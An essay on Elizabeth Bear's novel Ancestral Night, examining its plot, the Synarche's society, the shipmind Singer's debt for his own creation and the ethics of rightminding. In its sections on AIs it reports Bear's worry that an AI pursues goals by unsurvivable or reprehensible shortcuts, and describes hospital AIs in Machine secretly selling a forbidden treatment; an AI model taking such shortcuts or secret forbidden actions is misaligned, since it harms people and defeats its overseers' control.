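# Elizabeth Bear's novel Ancestral Night: the ship AI Singer and the practice of rightminding

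## The novel, its plot and the society it imagines

*Ancestral Night* (2019) is a space opera by the American writer Elizabeth Bear. Its narrator, the engineer Haimey Dz, salvages wrecked starships with a human pilot and Singer, a shipmind (an AI person who runs a starship and lives in its computers). All three belong to the Synarche, a government of many species, including humans and AIs. Its members practise rightminding, adjusting the brain so that a person is mentally well and fit to live with others. Pirates who reject both the Synarche and rightminding chase the crew across the galaxy, and in the quieter stretches the characters argue about how people ought to live.

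Bear, who is from Hartford, Connecticut, published her first novel in 2005 and won the John W. Campbell Award for Best New Writer that year. She has since won two Hugo Awards for short fiction and written many novels, including cyberpunk, a steampunk western and fantasies that draw on Norse myth and on Central Asia.

### The plot

Haimey narrates the novel as a log, which she began for herself but now suspects a court, a historian or even a pirate may hear. The opening chapter, posted on Simon & Schuster's *Ancestral Night* page, introduces most of the vocabulary a reader needs. Haimey has a fox, a brain implant that stores memories, links her to her crewmates' senses and lets her temporarily change her mood or alertness. The characters call this tuning, or bumping. Connla Kurucz, the pilot, tunes freely, partly to live up to the stoic ideals of Spartacus, the martial world he comes from.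 Haimey tunes sparingly, and apart from a few permanent adjustments, she insists on changes that wear off in about half a day.

Her reason is that she grew up in a clade, a closed community that engineers and conditions its members to agree. Hers was all female and was called Nyumba Yangu Haina Mlango, Swahili for "my house has no door". She got out about twenty years before the story starts.

Ships in this future travel faster than light by folding space around themselves. The idea comes from real, though very theoretical, physics. Bear told Buzzy Mag, in *Interview with author Elizabeth Bear*, that the name "white drive" is a nod to Sonny White, a NASA engineer who had talked the problem through with her. Occasionally a drive stalls halfway, trapping the ship in a pocket outside normal space. The only outside trace is a scar, a faint irregularity in the local gravity. Haimey's crew make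 their living by entering these scars and salvaging what they find.

In the first chapter they visit a scar far from the regular routes, where a corpse is orbiting. It is an Ativahika, a creature that lives in open space, grows up to ten kilometres long and looks something like a seahorse trailing kelp. Most people believe Ativahikas can think, although Haimey has never heard of one talking to anybody. Someone has cut off this one's fronds and limbs.

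Inside the scar, the crew find the ship responsible. A reader on NetGalley's *Ancestral Night* page explains that its operators were rendering down Ativahika flesh to make an expensive and highly addictive drug. The ship also has gravity without spinning, which no living species has managed. That points to the Koregoi, a civilisation that vanished long ago and left a few machines behind. Connla names the wreck the Milk Chocolate Marauder, a detail mentioned with evident enjoyment in *Ancestral Night (White Space #1)* (2019) on the blog Marzie's Reads.

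While exploring the wreck, Haimey sets off a booby trap that punctures her suit and skin, and something Koregoi enters her body. The Kirkus Reviews review of *Ancestral Night* describes it as a parasite without a mind of its own, which settles in her skin and lets her feel and push on gravity and find her way through folded space. A pirate ship arrives and opens fire before the crew can claim the wreck, and they flee with nothing but the parasite.

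The pirates are Freeporters, people outside the Synarche who reject rightminding and live partly by raiding. Their representative is Zanya Farweather, who is clever, amoral and, to Haimey's annoyance, very attractive. At the station where the crew take refuge, the administrator obstructs them, the authorities are corrupt, and Singer is summoned to a term of public service. The crew also gain a dependable ally there, the police officer Cheeirilaq, an enormous praying mantis. A treasure hunt then takes them to an ancient artefact caught at the giant black hole in the middle of the Milky Way, and on to a vast structure adrift between the galaxies (Naomi_uk72, 2019).

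Haimey loses contact with her crew and spends several weeks alone with Farweather aboard a Koregoi ship as it travels through space. They hunt each other, then talk. Lee Mandelo (2019), in *Folded Spaces*, calls this arc claustrophobic and reads the pair as two opposed value systems, one serving the self and the other the group. Farweather also has a practical motive, since the pirates have been after Haimey from early on for a secret she does not know she holds. The secret lies in the part of her past she trusts least, the death of her lover Niyara and the memories of it that other people have altered.

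The last third of the novel returns to battles and very large objects, including an artificial mind wrapped around a dying sun. Haimey and Farweather both face aliens far more powerful than either of their peoples, and the aliens behave more patiently than the humans do. Humans turn out to have wronged another advanced civilisation. Haimey thinks reconciliation is the right course but accepts that the injured side may refuse it, and she describes forgiveness as a choice that people have to keep making.

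New York Journal of Books' *Ancestral Night (White Space)* reports that Farweather chooses prison over having a computer regulate her mind, while Haimey returns to the Synarche and its ways of managing a brain. The reviewer found Haimey's decision surprising and thought it ran against the rest of the book. A critic in PopMatters' *‘Ancestral Night’ Is a Sweeping Space Saga for Intelligent Readers* was glad that Haimey hears the pirates out but is not converted, whereas a heroine of older science fiction would have been.

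### How the Synarche works

Bear shows the Synarche mostly from its edges. The crew live on the rim, and much of the action happens in transit, so Mandelo wanted to see how the society works and where its faults lie, and the Kirkus reviewer complained of learning little about how it operates. Haimey's narration makes the economics clear enough, but readers have to rely on Bear's interviews to understand how the government works. Some of those interviews date from 2020 and also cover the second White Space book.

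Everyone gets a basic income, called the guarantee. In return, people owe a limited amount of public service, and a lottery decides whose turn it is. Haimey, wondering who might hear her log, pictures a panel of a judge, a couple of AIs and members of several species whose numbers came up that year. The Synarche also expects people to do something that justifies the resources they use, but it counts artistic, intellectual and emotional work, and it does not value work for its own sake. When Farweather says that lazy people exploit such a system, Haimey answers that busywork has no value to anybody and that "there's enough for everybody." Kara.Reviews' *Review of Ancestral Night* adds a condition that seems right, which is that people have to be good to each other about it.

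The other half of the economy is obligation, what a member owes the Synarche for the resources he or she has used. On the salvage trip, for example, the crew use resources to fly out to the rim, and the Synarche wants them to recoup those resources and, if possible, add to them. Whether they come out ahead depends on what they bring home. A sound hull earns some credit. A lost passenger ship earns more, since the shipping line, the owners of the cargo and the passengers' families may all contribute. A packet ship full of information or an ancient wreck is better still. A smuggler's ship would be a disappointment, unless it carried stolen art, in which case the authorities might forgive some of the debt.

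It is a little unclear how obligation fits with the guarantee. Haimey says that on one of the Core worlds she could live in comfort and never have to justify what she uses, so obligation seems to fall most heavily on people who want something expensive, such as their own starship. She chose the harder life because she wants independence. Singer had less choice, because he owes the cost of his own creation.

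No one in the book is a politician. When the critic Liz Bourke pointed this out in a profile for Publishers Weekly, Bear replied that this was one of the ways in which the novel is political. In PopMatters' *Sci-fi/Fantasy Writer Elizabeth Bear on Diversity, Mental Health, and Queers in Space*, she described how the Synarche makes policy without politicians. Enthusiasts run policy simulations for fun, and their results feed into decisions. AI systems work through the detail, while others look for the worst possible outcome of any proposal. Many people also give their judgement, and the system takes something like an average.

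That last part has a basis in practice. When many people guess at an unknown quantity, combining their guesses with suitable statistics can give a surprisingly accurate result. Bear told Buzzy Mag that searchers had located lost submarines this way. A submarine has a true position, though, and it is less obvious that a question about taxes or laws has a correct answer. Bear concedes that her scheme would need far more computing power than existed in 2020.

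Haimey is a believer, and she sees democracy as "a low-tech hack" that was the best people could manage at the time but tended to let whoever dominated socially impose their norms on everyone else. Singer is fond of the subject too. *Ancestral Night, Elizabeth Bear* (RogerBW, 2020) quotes a passage in which he explains that government is a social contract that exists only because people say it does. Connla remarks that consciousness isn't a thing you can touch either, and Haimey tells him to stop encouraging Singer and fly the tug.

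The Synarche has no army and, according to PopMatters, no police, only a Judiciary that deals with "mal-adaptive behaviour" and treats wrongdoers instead of punishing them. This description simplifies the novel. Bear calls Cheeirilaq a "space cop", the Judiciary's ships have names that suggest they are armed, such as *I'll Explain It To You Slowly*, and Farweather goes to prison because she refuses treatment.

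Bear has described several times how this society began. Some centuries before the story, ecological collapse nearly wiped out humanity, an episode the characters call the Eschaton. The rich left Earth in generation ships, on which people live and die during voyages that last centuries. Those who stayed had little money and no way out. Bear says in Locus' *Elizabeth Bear* that they decided they would rather repair things than die, and that they needed to repair themselves first: "how do we rewire our brains to make ourselves grownups?" She took part of the idea from Rebecca Solnit's *A Paradise Built in Hell*, a study of how generously people treat one another in disasters. Bear wondered whether people could enter that state of mind deliberately and stay in it after the disaster.

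So in her scheme rightminding came first and good government followed. That order matters to the quarrel with the Freeporters because, if she is right, nobody can keep the Synarche's comforts without the changes to the brain that made them possible.

### How Bear came to write it

By the early 2010s Bear had moved away from science fiction, mainly because publishers were not buying it from her. She told Simon Spanton, then her editor at the British publisher Gollancz, that nobody was paying her to write big space operas any more. He asked what would happen if Gollancz did. She sold the book in 2014, and Gollancz passed the American rights to Saga Press.

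Work on the novel then stalled. Bear fell ill in 2015 and asked for more time, she moved house and married, and Spanton left the company. After the US election of November 2016, she felt unable to continue her draft, a political story with many points of view, something like the *Expanse* novels. She threw it out and started again with a single narrator, a woman who finds that her memory is unreliable. The book was at one stage due in July 2018, a date still given in her Science Friday biography, but it came out in March 2019. Bear told Publishers Weekly that the delay had improved the book, because American politics had changed so much in the meantime and she had decided she wanted to talk about it.

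While rewriting, Bear also noticed that the new book shared its distant past with her Jacob's Ladder trilogy (*Dust*, *Chill* and *Grail*), which is set on a generation ship. Both histories include the collapse and the flight of the rich.

Bear's ideas about government came partly from a paid project she did for Microsoft a few years before the novel was published. She cannot disclose the details, but the project led to discussions of distributed government, in which many people share decisions that a few leaders would otherwise make. She came away convinced that hierarchies perform badly, and worst in a crisis. She says modern democracies still run on political theory from the seventeenth century or earlier. She often says that "government is a technology", and she sees no reason why people should have stopped improving it.

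Bear credits C. J. Cherryh for her interest in trade, negotiation and contact with aliens, and for her habit of setting separate novels in one universe. The space archaeology comes from Andre Norton's stories, as does the sense that civilisations have been rising and disappearing for so long that a salvage crew might come across their remains. Iain M. Banks is her closest model, though she disagrees with him about the role of AIs. In his Culture novels, a rich and tolerant society leaves most of its important decisions to AIs, which have the processing power to make them well. Bear told Thornton (2020), in *Interview with Elizabeth Bear (ANCESTRAL NIGHT)*, that she did not want the AIs to just fix everything. She said that an AI given a goal will find a way to reach it, possibly by a shortcut that humans cannot survive. In the Synarche, AIs therefore advise, calculate and keep the accounts,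 but share decisions with everybody else.

This comes from Bear's complaint that space opera offers either empires and republics on the old pattern or a society of plenty that just works, with no explanation of how it works or what is wrong with it. She wanted to explain both. In Barnes & Noble's *Elizabeth Bear Answers 6 Questions About Her Return to Sci-Fi*, she said that the Synarche is not a utopia and that she meant the book to discuss its shortcomings. She also mentioned to Popular Science Books Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", about people who leave a comfortable city because its comfort depends on cruelty. Bear asked what would happen if they could change the city, and how much freedom they might fairly give up to do so.

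Bear calls the novel an argument with itself about social control and personal control, and she does not claim to have the answer. In several interviews she repeats the maxim "Everybody's utopia is somebody else's dystopia". She therefore could not make the Freeporters mere villains, since they have to be people for whom the Synarche really is the dystopia. It is less clear that she gave them a fair hearing. She recalled to Thornton that her character notes described them as "gaslighting libertarian space pirates", and added that many Americans had spent the previous four years having much the same conversation over the family dinner table.

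## Singer: a person in law who owes for his own creation

Like the Freeporters, Singer has grounds for complaint against the Synarche, although Haimey does most of the worrying about these grievances. In the opening chapter, which is on the Simon & Schuster page, he asks what he can do for her. Before answering, she thinks about the limits his makers built into him and how much his position resembles the one she ran away from. Then she asks how far they are from the scar, keeping these thoughts out of her voice.

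### Who owns Singer

Singer's crew named him. The authorities gave him only a registration number, 657-2929-04, and a class, salvage tug. This probably reflects the ship's small size more than contempt for AIs, because bigger vessels have official names. The ambulance in *Machine* (2020), the second White Space novel, is officially *I Race To Seek the Living*, though her crew call her Sally in the opening chapter published by Fantasy Book Cafe (2020).

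Singer is both the ship and the mind in it. Haimey and Connla do not own him, because "You can't own a sentience in civilized space." A little later, though, Haimey daydreams about finding a very valuable wreck, and the one purchase she imagines is buying Singer out of copyright so that he would own his code.

These two statements are barely compatible. The Synarche forbids owning a person, but somebody wrote Singer's code, and somebody still holds the rights to it. Haimey does not say who, or what the rights allow. If they resemble copyright today, the holder can decide who copies the code and who changes it. For Singer, a copy might be a second Singer, and a change to the code would be a change to him. So although he has no owner, he lacks much of what people ordinarily mean by owning oneself.

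His makers also limited what he can set out to do. Haimey calls him a born problem-solver, as long as someone gives him a problem and some parameters. She says artificial personalities have deliberately restricted self-direction and agency. She thinks the reasons are too obvious to explain, and mentions the horror dramas about rogue ones.

Singer has a personality despite these limits. He likes having a male identity, though most ships are "she" or "they". He enjoys wordplay and coincidences, and he finds almost everything fascinating, including lasers, tea and porcelain. When the crew come across the dead Ativahika, Singer wants to investigate. Haimey is curious too but thinks the risk unnecessary, and they carry on to the scar. He evidently has wishes and voices them, but he does not seem able to act on them alone.

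### The debt and Haimey's objections

A critic in PopMatters explains the Synarche's reasoning. An AI is a sentient being and, like any other, deserves to pursue its own fulfilment. But programming and building it used up resources, so it works for its vessel until it has repaid them. After that, it can presumably do as it likes.

Charging Singer for his own creation is more defensible than it first appears. One reader on NetGalley describes all three crew members as working off debts, so Singer is not the only one who owes. Unlike slavery, his debt also has an end, at least on paper. The Synarche also has limited resources. Campbell (2022), in *Review of Machine*, notes that resources in Iain M. Banks's Culture are effectively unlimited, whereas Bear's characters have to argue about how to allocate them. A society like the Culture would have no reason to charge a new mind for its own construction.

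Singer may not be able to pay soon. The crew's last two claims yielded nothing. Haimey chose to work on the rim, where income is uncertain, and she does not mention whether Singer had any say in it. She also counts his release from copyright among her fantasies of untold wealth, which suggests that towing wrecks will not cover it soon. It is unclear whether the price of the copyright equals the debt for building him.

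Haimey first objects that producing and raising a human being also takes a lot of resources, and that no child asked for them. If making a mind puts that mind in debt, every child should start life owing the Synarche for its upbringing.

Engineers build an AI for a particular job at a known cost, and unlike a baby, it can start work at once. These differences make it easier to bill the AI, but they don't explain why it owes the money. Ordinarily whoever orders a thing pays for it, and Singer did not order his own creation. A better defense of the debt might be that humans owe the Synarche too. But Haimey could avoid the question by moving to a Core world, while Singer was in debt before he had had a chance to use anything.

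Haimey's second objection comes from her own past. Fantasy Literature's *Ancestral Night by Elizabeth Bear* explains that her clade engineered contentment into its children to make the community easier to manage. She remembers herself much as she describes Singer: "a happy worker" who agreed with everyone, without much will to argue for herself or enough agency to set off in her own direction.

Haimey does not quite condemn the limits, and says such "programmed shackles" might be just as well. A NetGalley reader finds her torn over the laws governing AIs, although she argues vehemently for other practices that serve the general good. Her doubt still weakens the case for the debt. A worker's willingness normally counts in favour of an arrangement, but much less if his makers decided how willing he would be. Haimey mentions that Singer has never complained about lacking an official name, but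 presumably few people in her clade complained either.

Singer's own view of his debt is harder to establish, because the lines that reviewers quote concern politics in general and never mention it. garik16 (2019), in *SciFi/Fantasy Book Review*, found his views on freedom, debt and obligations to the greater good really interesting. Lee Mandelo, in *Folded Spaces*, counted the debates with Singer about coercion and compliance, and about who gives up what and why, among the book's best.

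In the conversation about government that RogerBW quotes, before Singer gets to the social contract, he says that government either rests on force or "derives from the will of the governed." He does not seem to think he lives under a government that rests on force. But his makers decided how much will he would have, so the two kinds are hard to tell apart in his case. He is fairly relaxed about such things, and expects people who have been programmed to be ethical to be careful about how far they take the programming.

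### Who depends on whom

Singer is a colleague aboard the tug. Kara.Reviews counts him as one of a three-person crew, and Marzie's Reads calls them "a family of sorts". They joke constantly. When Connla asks whether Singer is awake, he replies that he is more awake than Connla. When the humans speculate about pirates, he reminds them that pirates dislike the word. According to a BookPage review that Simon & Schuster quotes, he calls creatures that breathe air "slowbrains".

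They also share their senses through a link called senso. Haimey senses the scar through Singer's instruments, which suit space much better than her eyes. Connla sinks his arms up to the elbows in his console to receive Singer's full senso while he directs the ship. Singer does the flying, because no unaugmented human mind could manage the calculations. The humans live inside him, with lettuce and radishes growing along his walls, and would not survive long anywhere else in space.

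Haimey depends on Singer most for regulating her own mind. According to garik16, she has given him moment-to-moment control of her fox so that he can lower her stress and prepare her for whatever is happening. This is surprising because she is so wary of tuning, and in the opening chapter Singer sometimes has to nag her into it.

A passage that RogerBW quotes suggests an explanation. Before Haimey switches off an inconvenient part of her brain for an hour, she sets a timer that stops her from doing it again until the first dose has worn off. She considers this essential for anyone doing it alone, because people who have turned off their common sense rarely want it back. With Singer at the controls, she has company whose judgement stays intact while hers is impaired. She also already thinks that people would be like him if they made sense.

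But the arrangement gives him enormous power over her. When Thornton pointed out that AIs and other outsiders can see into the rightminding process, Bear added that people can use it for social control or domestic abuse. In principle, Singer could soothe away Haimey's worries about his shackles. She still has those worries in the opening chapter, which gives some reason to think he does not.

Each of them could therefore do the other serious harm, though their positions are not quite equal. Haimey handed over her fox and can presumably take it back, whereas Singer would have to buy his code, which he never handed over.

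His crew's friendship partly answers the complaint about his status. Haimey and Connla named him and ask what he wants, and when Haimey looks back at the Milky Way and feels homesick, she reminds herself that Singer is her home. But if she ever got rich, she would spend the money on buying his freedom, which means he is not yet free. His decent treatment also depends on who is aboard. Haimey gathers that he was not always a tugboat, so he may have had other crews, and he could have worse ones. Even Haimey and Connla, kind as they are, have a ship to fly partly because Singer owes it his work.

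He also can't solve this by leaving, as Haimey did. The Freeporters talk about freedom more than anyone else in the novel, but a NetGalley reader describes them as shunning artificial intelligence, so they seem unlikely to take him in.

Singer is also summoned to public service, as humans are. Only a member of a society owes it that kind of duty, so in this respect he looks like a full citizen. But in addition to the service everyone owes, he owes for his own creation.

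### Why Bear's AIs do not run everything

Several reviewers compare the Synarche with the Culture. A Locus review, which Bear's agent quotes in *Ancestral Night by Elizabeth Bear*, calls it "clearly a cousin", down to the sarcastic ship names. The main difference comes from Bear's worry that an AI will reach its goal by a shortcut. She told Thornton that humans might find such shortcuts "unsurvivable or reprehensible". The word "reprehensible" extends the worry to plans that would leave everyone alive but that decent people would refuse.

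This is a reasonable motive for limiting Singer, but the limits Haimey describes do not fit it very well. Restricting an AI's self-direction stops it from choosing its own goals, but Bear is worried about how an AI will pursue a goal that somebody else gave it. An AI with no ambitions could still kill people as a shortcut to what its crew asked for. The parameters Haimey mentions would help more, if the crew thought of the right ones. The Synarche's other safeguard, shared decisions, does not require anybody to shackle AIs.

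How far AIs share in government is debatable, since the reviewer at Kara.Reviews had the impression that AIs in the Core set policy. If that is right, the Synarche lets some AIs set policy while requiring others to work off the cost of their own construction.

*Machine* shows that sharing decisions does not guarantee good ones either. It is set on Core General, a huge hospital station that AIs run with members of many species. As Campbell explains, the hospital lost funding in an earlier crisis, and its managers made up the difference by secretly selling the very rich a form of immortality that the Synarche regards as a serious wrong. This is a reprehensible shortcut to a good end, much as Bear describes, but many others helped the AIs take it.

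### AIs in the later novels

In *Machine*, AIs have the rights of "synizens", the Synarche's word for its citizens, according to SciFi Mind's *Machine (White Space 2) by Elizabeth Bear*. Sally, the ambulance's shipmind, works much as Singer does. She relays what each crew member senses to the others, and she can adjust the brain chemistry of the narrator, rescue doctor Llyn Jens, when anxiety is high. She also seems to have some initiative, as Sevhina (2024) writes in *Machine* that the ship's AI decides to take one last call before reporting for something like jury duty.

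These rights do not protect AIs from the risks of being made of code. A contagious meme infects the hospital's AIs and threatens others across the galaxy. It arrives with Helen, the mind of a generation ship that left Earth about six hundred years earlier. Helen has lost much of her memory and is stuck in a robot body that the reviewer at SciFi Mind calls strangely sexualised. She is an extreme example of what can happen to a mind when others can reduce its memory and body, and her condition makes Haimey's wish for Singer to own his code look practical.

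*The Folded Sky* (2025), the third novel, concerns a much larger AI, the Baomind, which Bear describes in her newsletter as an intelligence as vast as a stellar system, orbiting a dying red giant. It appears to be the same mind that the characters meet around a dying sun in *Ancestral Night*. The heroine, Sunya Song, crosses the galaxy to make contact with it. Freeport pirates attack the research station there because they believe artificial intelligence is an abomination they must destroy. In *Book Launch Week Means You Hear From Me Often*, Bear (2025) quotes a review that lists artificial intelligence and xenophobia among the book's big ideas.

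The Synarche's treatment of AIs looks better next to the pirates' hostility. Although Singer owes the Synarche for his creation, it does at least want him to exist.

### Whether Singer is a full person

Haimey's best argument for Singer's personhood is a comparison with herself. Alone with Farweather on the Koregoi ship, she learns how much of her personality other people programmed, and she is tempted to conclude that there is no real Haimey. A NetGalley reader explains that Haimey cannot accept this because Singer was programmed too, and she has never thought him any less a person for it. She makes a similar point in the opening chapter, where she says that his bantering manner is just code, but so is she, running on worse hardware.

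The argument helps Singer but raises a problem for the Synarche. If a designed mind with a restricted will is still a person, Singer's makers restricted a person's will before he could object and charged him for the work. If such a mind were not a person, the restrictions would be ordinary engineering and the debt would be bookkeeping.

A defender of the Synarche could answer that nobody designs their own will, since genes and parents shape everyone's and no one agrees to be born. That is true, but Haimey eventually got out of her clade and can now choose most of her own settings. If copyright still means what it does today, Singer needs somebody's permission to change his. The main question is whether he can be a full person while someone else holds the rights to the will he would need to object.

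## Rightminding: the case for it, the case against it and where they part

Unlike Singer, Haimey and most other people in the Synarche can alter much of their own minds whenever they like. Haimey and Farweather spend much of the novel arguing about whether this makes the Synarche's citizens freer or only easier to govern.

### What the fox changes

Kara.Reviews explains that the memories in a fox are supposedly "objective" versions of the ones in the brain. The reviewer at Fantasy Literature, a neuroscientist who vouches for Bear's science, describes people adjusting the flow of their neurotransmitters, the chemicals that pass signals between brain cells, to soothe themselves or get ready for a fight. In the passage about the timer that RogerBW quotes, Haimey also needs "a little magnetism" to switch off parts of her brain.

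Tuning is routine. In the opening chapter on the Simon & Schuster page, Haimey can't sleep during her rest shift. She could tune for sleep, but the ship will arrive too soon for her to get much rest, so she weighs tuning for wakefulness against taking caffeine. Later, when the ship takes a long time to slow down, she gives in, tunes and naps. These changes are temporary, but rightminding can also make lasting corrections for mental illness and antisocial tendencies. Haimey has had as much rightminding as she can tolerate and still has nightmares.

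She is wary of tuning partly because she flirted with chemical dependency after she left her clade, and the fox looks to her like another crutch. She also finds her constant alertness useful. But she still pushes her worries out of her mind by ordinary effort. She insists, in a joke at her own expense, that this is totally different from Connla repressing his, because she does it on purpose. Her habit complicates the Freeporters' praise of natural feeling, since people were editing their moods long before anyone had an implant.

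Sex is the main exception to Haimey's caution. According to garik16, she has turned off her hormones to avoid feeling attracted to anyone. Lee Mandelo's *Folded Spaces* traces this decision to trauma. But in a passage that a NetGalley reader quotes, Haimey admits that Farweather's charisma still gets past all her safeguards. She finds it hard to stop responding to a powerful person "without also turning off your humanity."

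Connla is bolder and turns off his conscience before taking what garik16 calls psychopathic risks, so that worry won't make him blunder. Haimey thinks he might mature if he tuned less, but she considers it "his brain and his chem and his business." That seems too generous, since he flies the ship she lives on.

The Synarche also uses rightminding in criminal cases. Haimey remarks that some people still "elude rightminding" so thoroughly that they enjoy their pleasures more if somebody else suffers for them. Offenders can choose treatment or prison. So people may adjust their own brains, or a friend (Singer, in Haimey's case), the adults who raised them, or a court may do it.

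### *Grail* and "Covenant"

Bear told Thornton in 2020 that she had been playing with rightminding in her stories for ten or twelve years. According to Kirkus Reviews, Octavia Butler and current work in neurology led her to wonder whether humans could grow up as a species.

In *Grail* (2011), the last of the Jacob's Ladder books, the heavily modified people of a generation ship reach a planet where other humans have already settled. The settlers have corrected their minds, and each group finds the other alarming. The critic Russ Allbery admired how Bear alternates between the two sides in telling of their meeting, which left him about equally sympathetic to both and equally estranged from them. *Ancestral Night* has no scenes from Farweather's side, so readers get her arguments only as Haimey reports them.

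In her short story *Covenant*, published in Slate in 2014, Bear worked out what treatment might mean for a criminal. The narrator has murdered thirteen women. Doctors grow new neurons from the narrator's stem cells, modify them to respond to light, and put them into the brain. In a second operation they implant sensors, processors and tiny lights. The device monitors the brain and stimulates the regions that deal with ethics, empathy and compassion. The lights go off when the brain activates those regions by itself, as the narrator's does when she runs.

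No court can impose the procedure on the killer, but he can volunteer for it, and the alternative is life in a cell eight feet by twelve. He calls it "mind control", while the woman explaining it calls it "mind repair". She gets him to agree by playing on his vanity, since he is sure he can beat the treatment.

The narrator, a murderer who was treated and also chose to become a woman, is horrified by what she remembers. She thanks her therapist for the lives the treatment has saved, but not for saving her own. When another murderer kidnaps her, she escapes and is tempted to let herself freeze to death. She runs for the police instead, because otherwise he will take more women. Her story makes it hard to wish that the doctors had left her untreated.

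In the story, the Supreme Court has ruled that removing memories is a form of the death penalty, so the state left the killer's memories intact and could remove only her pleasure in them. Haimey's memories had no such legal protection.

### The case for rightminding

Haimey tells Farweather that nobody else controls what she feels. She says that without rightminding she would be at the mercy of a lot of messy evolution, and that with it she is "more me, and less whatever random genetics and misadventure have installed." PopMatters, which quotes the exchange, adds that she opposes using it to excess but thinks it silly to do without it when it would help.

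Bear defends rightminding by comparing it with medicine. She told Thornton that we understand mental illness about as well as we understood heart disease in 1950, and that a great leap is still to come. She also likes a friend's lapel button with the message that if a fault goes away when you take your medication, it probably wasn't a fault in your character.

This is also her answer to *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel about a state that keeps its citizens docile with a pleasant drug. Bear told Locus that Huxley treats such drugs purely as a means of social control, and that doctors did once sedate people who could not bear the lives expected of them. But she thinks good psychiatric medication can make patients "less reactive and more forceful and more capable". Such patients can fix what is wrong with their lives and are presumably harder to control. She mentions Robert Anton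 Wilson's *Illuminatus* books in *Ancestral Night* because their characters use drugs to break free of social control.

The comparison with depression suits Haimey's anxiety very well. It suits the Synarche less well, because Bear extends it to things like screaming at each other on street corners and needing to feel better than somebody else. Depressed people usually want to be rid of their depression, but people who enjoy looking down on their neighbours may be content as they are, even if their neighbours would like them cured.

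Fantasy Literature quotes Singer's view that people programmed to be ethical grow more careful about programming others. This offers some comfort to anyone who fears that such cures will spread without limit. It also distinguishes the Synarche from a clade, since people conditioned merely to agree would have no reason to stop. But it only works if the first programmers got ethics roughly right. If they had left out respect for other people's choices, their successors would have no qualms about programming others.

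### The case against it

The Freeporters hold that a feeling isn't real unless it comes naturally. This argument is weak by itself, because it would also apply to the effects of Haimey's coffee. Farweather makes a stronger argument when she attacks Haimey's unselfishness. She can't believe that anyone would put other people's well-being above their own. She points out that Haimey gets a lot of her validation from serving other people's needs, and asks, "Who serves yours?"

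Haimey replies that feeling valuable to a community may be exactly what she needs. Her clade set out to produce contented, obliging members, so Farweather would expect her to say this, though it would be a good answer from most people. garik16 shares this doubt, asking whether her instinct to work for the greater good is her own or was put there by others. Any society gains from members who give a lot and ask for little, so it has a motive to treat selfishness as an illness.

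Farweather also goes to prison for her beliefs. The reviewer at New York Journal of Books thinks she has the most agency of anyone in the novel, while Haimey ends up as "a returning servant to her programming." The reviewer at Kara.Reviews considers Farweather an obviously bad person but in one sense "far freer" than Haimey and her crew, and admits that rightminding "weirds me out". On Goodreads, the science writer Brian Clegg also sided more with Farweather, though he puts this down partly to the appeal of morally ambiguous characters.

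Bear's concession to Thornton about social control and domestic abuse considerably strengthens the case against rightminding, because Haimey has faced both dangers. A NetGalley reader explains that Haimey left her clade with no practice at resolving conflicts, which made her an easy target for anyone acting in bad faith.

Farweather is less convincing about what should replace the Synarche. A reader on BookWyrm complains that the Synarche's opponents seem more antisocial than ideologically coherent, and that they serve mostly to make Haimey think. The complaint seems fair, because pirates make the people they rob less free, and a philosophy of freedom ought to account for that.

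### Whether a shaped mind can consent

Naomi_uk72 explains that Synarche law entitled Haimey to spend a year away from her clade. Haimey got into trouble with a girlfriend during that year, and afterwards somebody suppressed or rewrote her memories of it.

The Synarche appears to have made the change to Haimey's mind. Gary, a Goodreads reader, reports that the clade used Haimey's implants to brainwash her and make her complicit in its crimes, and that the Synarche later used them to remove her memories of those crimes. One reader on NetGalley describes her as "judicially brainwashed" after surviving a terrorist attack. Another says that she "had to undergo a conditioning procedure" to function again. No reviewer mentions her agreeing to it, and "had to" suggests that she had little choice. According to Marzie's Reads, she starts the novel knowing some of the reasons for the change but not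 exactly what it involved.

Even if Haimey did agree, her consent would have meant very little, because her clade had raised her to be agreeable. But the Synarche had no unshaped Haimey to ask. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient is too ill to decide, and they may reasonably act first and ask for approval once the patient recovers. The Synarche could have used this defense if it had told Haimey everything later, but she could hardly approve of changes without knowing what they were.

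The same difficulty applies to people who refuse treatment. The Goodreads reader Sarah explains that the members of Haimey's clade, faced with separation and the same rewriting of their memories, killed one another and all the children. The adults were refusing treatment, but others had conditioned them to live as one, and nobody had asked the children. If conditioning makes consent worthless, it ought to make this refusal worthless too. But it would be dangerous to let the authorities ignore a refusal whenever they dislike its origins, because most convictions come partly from the people around us, as Farweather's horror of treatment presumably does.

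The pirate Farweather eventually unblocks Haimey's memories and, by Sarah's account, persuades Haimey to let her do it. This is the only change to her memory that Haimey is known to have agreed to. Even this is not a very good example of consent, because Farweather is holding her captive and wants the secret in those memories.

### Whether there is an original self

When Farweather praises unedited feeling, she assumes that a truer Haimey exists beneath the settings. Mandelo doubts that anyone has such a core. In Mandelo's reading, everyone is formed by experiences that other people have influenced, and the fox only makes the process more direct. Mandelo compares this to the idea in queer theory that a social construct can still be real to the person who lives it.

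Haimey spends part of the novel with her fox off. In a passage quoted on NetGalley, she recalls being "labile, weepy, angry" (labile means that her moods swung) and finding her own head an unpleasant place to live. She still managed to do everything she needed to do. At first she takes the credit. Then she wonders whether it belongs to somebody she was only pretending to be while her programmed self was offline, and she decides she has no idea who she is.

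Haimey is mainly more miserable without her fox implant, which counts against Farweather's theory. But she learns that she can cope without it, which she might not have guessed. Turning it off could not have shown much more than that, because it doesn't undo her childhood and so could not reveal a version of her that nobody had shaped.

If Mandelo is right, Haimey has a problem too, because it is not obvious what she means by saying that rightminding makes her more herself when there is no self for her to be more of. She may mean that it makes her more like the person she would choose to be. In that case, an adjustment is hers if she chose it and knew what it would do. That includes her naps and probably her switched-off sexuality, but not what the clade and the Synarche did to her.

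People can also suffer from having their minds edited, whether or not they have a core self. The narrator of "Covenant" can't tell whether the doctors unmade the killer or left him in the back of her mind, "gagged and chained up, but watching." Haimey spent years feeling guilty about events she remembered wrongly, and she couldn't come to terms with what she had done until she knew what it was.

### Whether anyone can refuse

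Nobody punishes Haimey for tuning so little, although Connla thinks she is being childish. An ordinary citizen can apparently refuse much of rightminding, but it is less clear that anyone can refuse all of it. The novelist Sherwood Smith, writing on Goodreads, calls what Haimey does "government mandated self-medicating", which is hard to reconcile with Haimey's boast that nobody else controls what she feels.

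There is also social pressure to use rightminding. When a man makes advances to Haimey, she apologises and says she only likes girls. He suggests she could get that fixed, since surely it is a bit of a sophipathology, the characters' word for a socially unhealthy way of thinking. She answers that she likes who she is, then tells the reader that this was a little white lie. The reviewer in Boston Public Library's *Diversity in Sci-Fi*, who is a lesbian, found the exchange disturbing and wondered whether Haimey dislikes herself for being gay.

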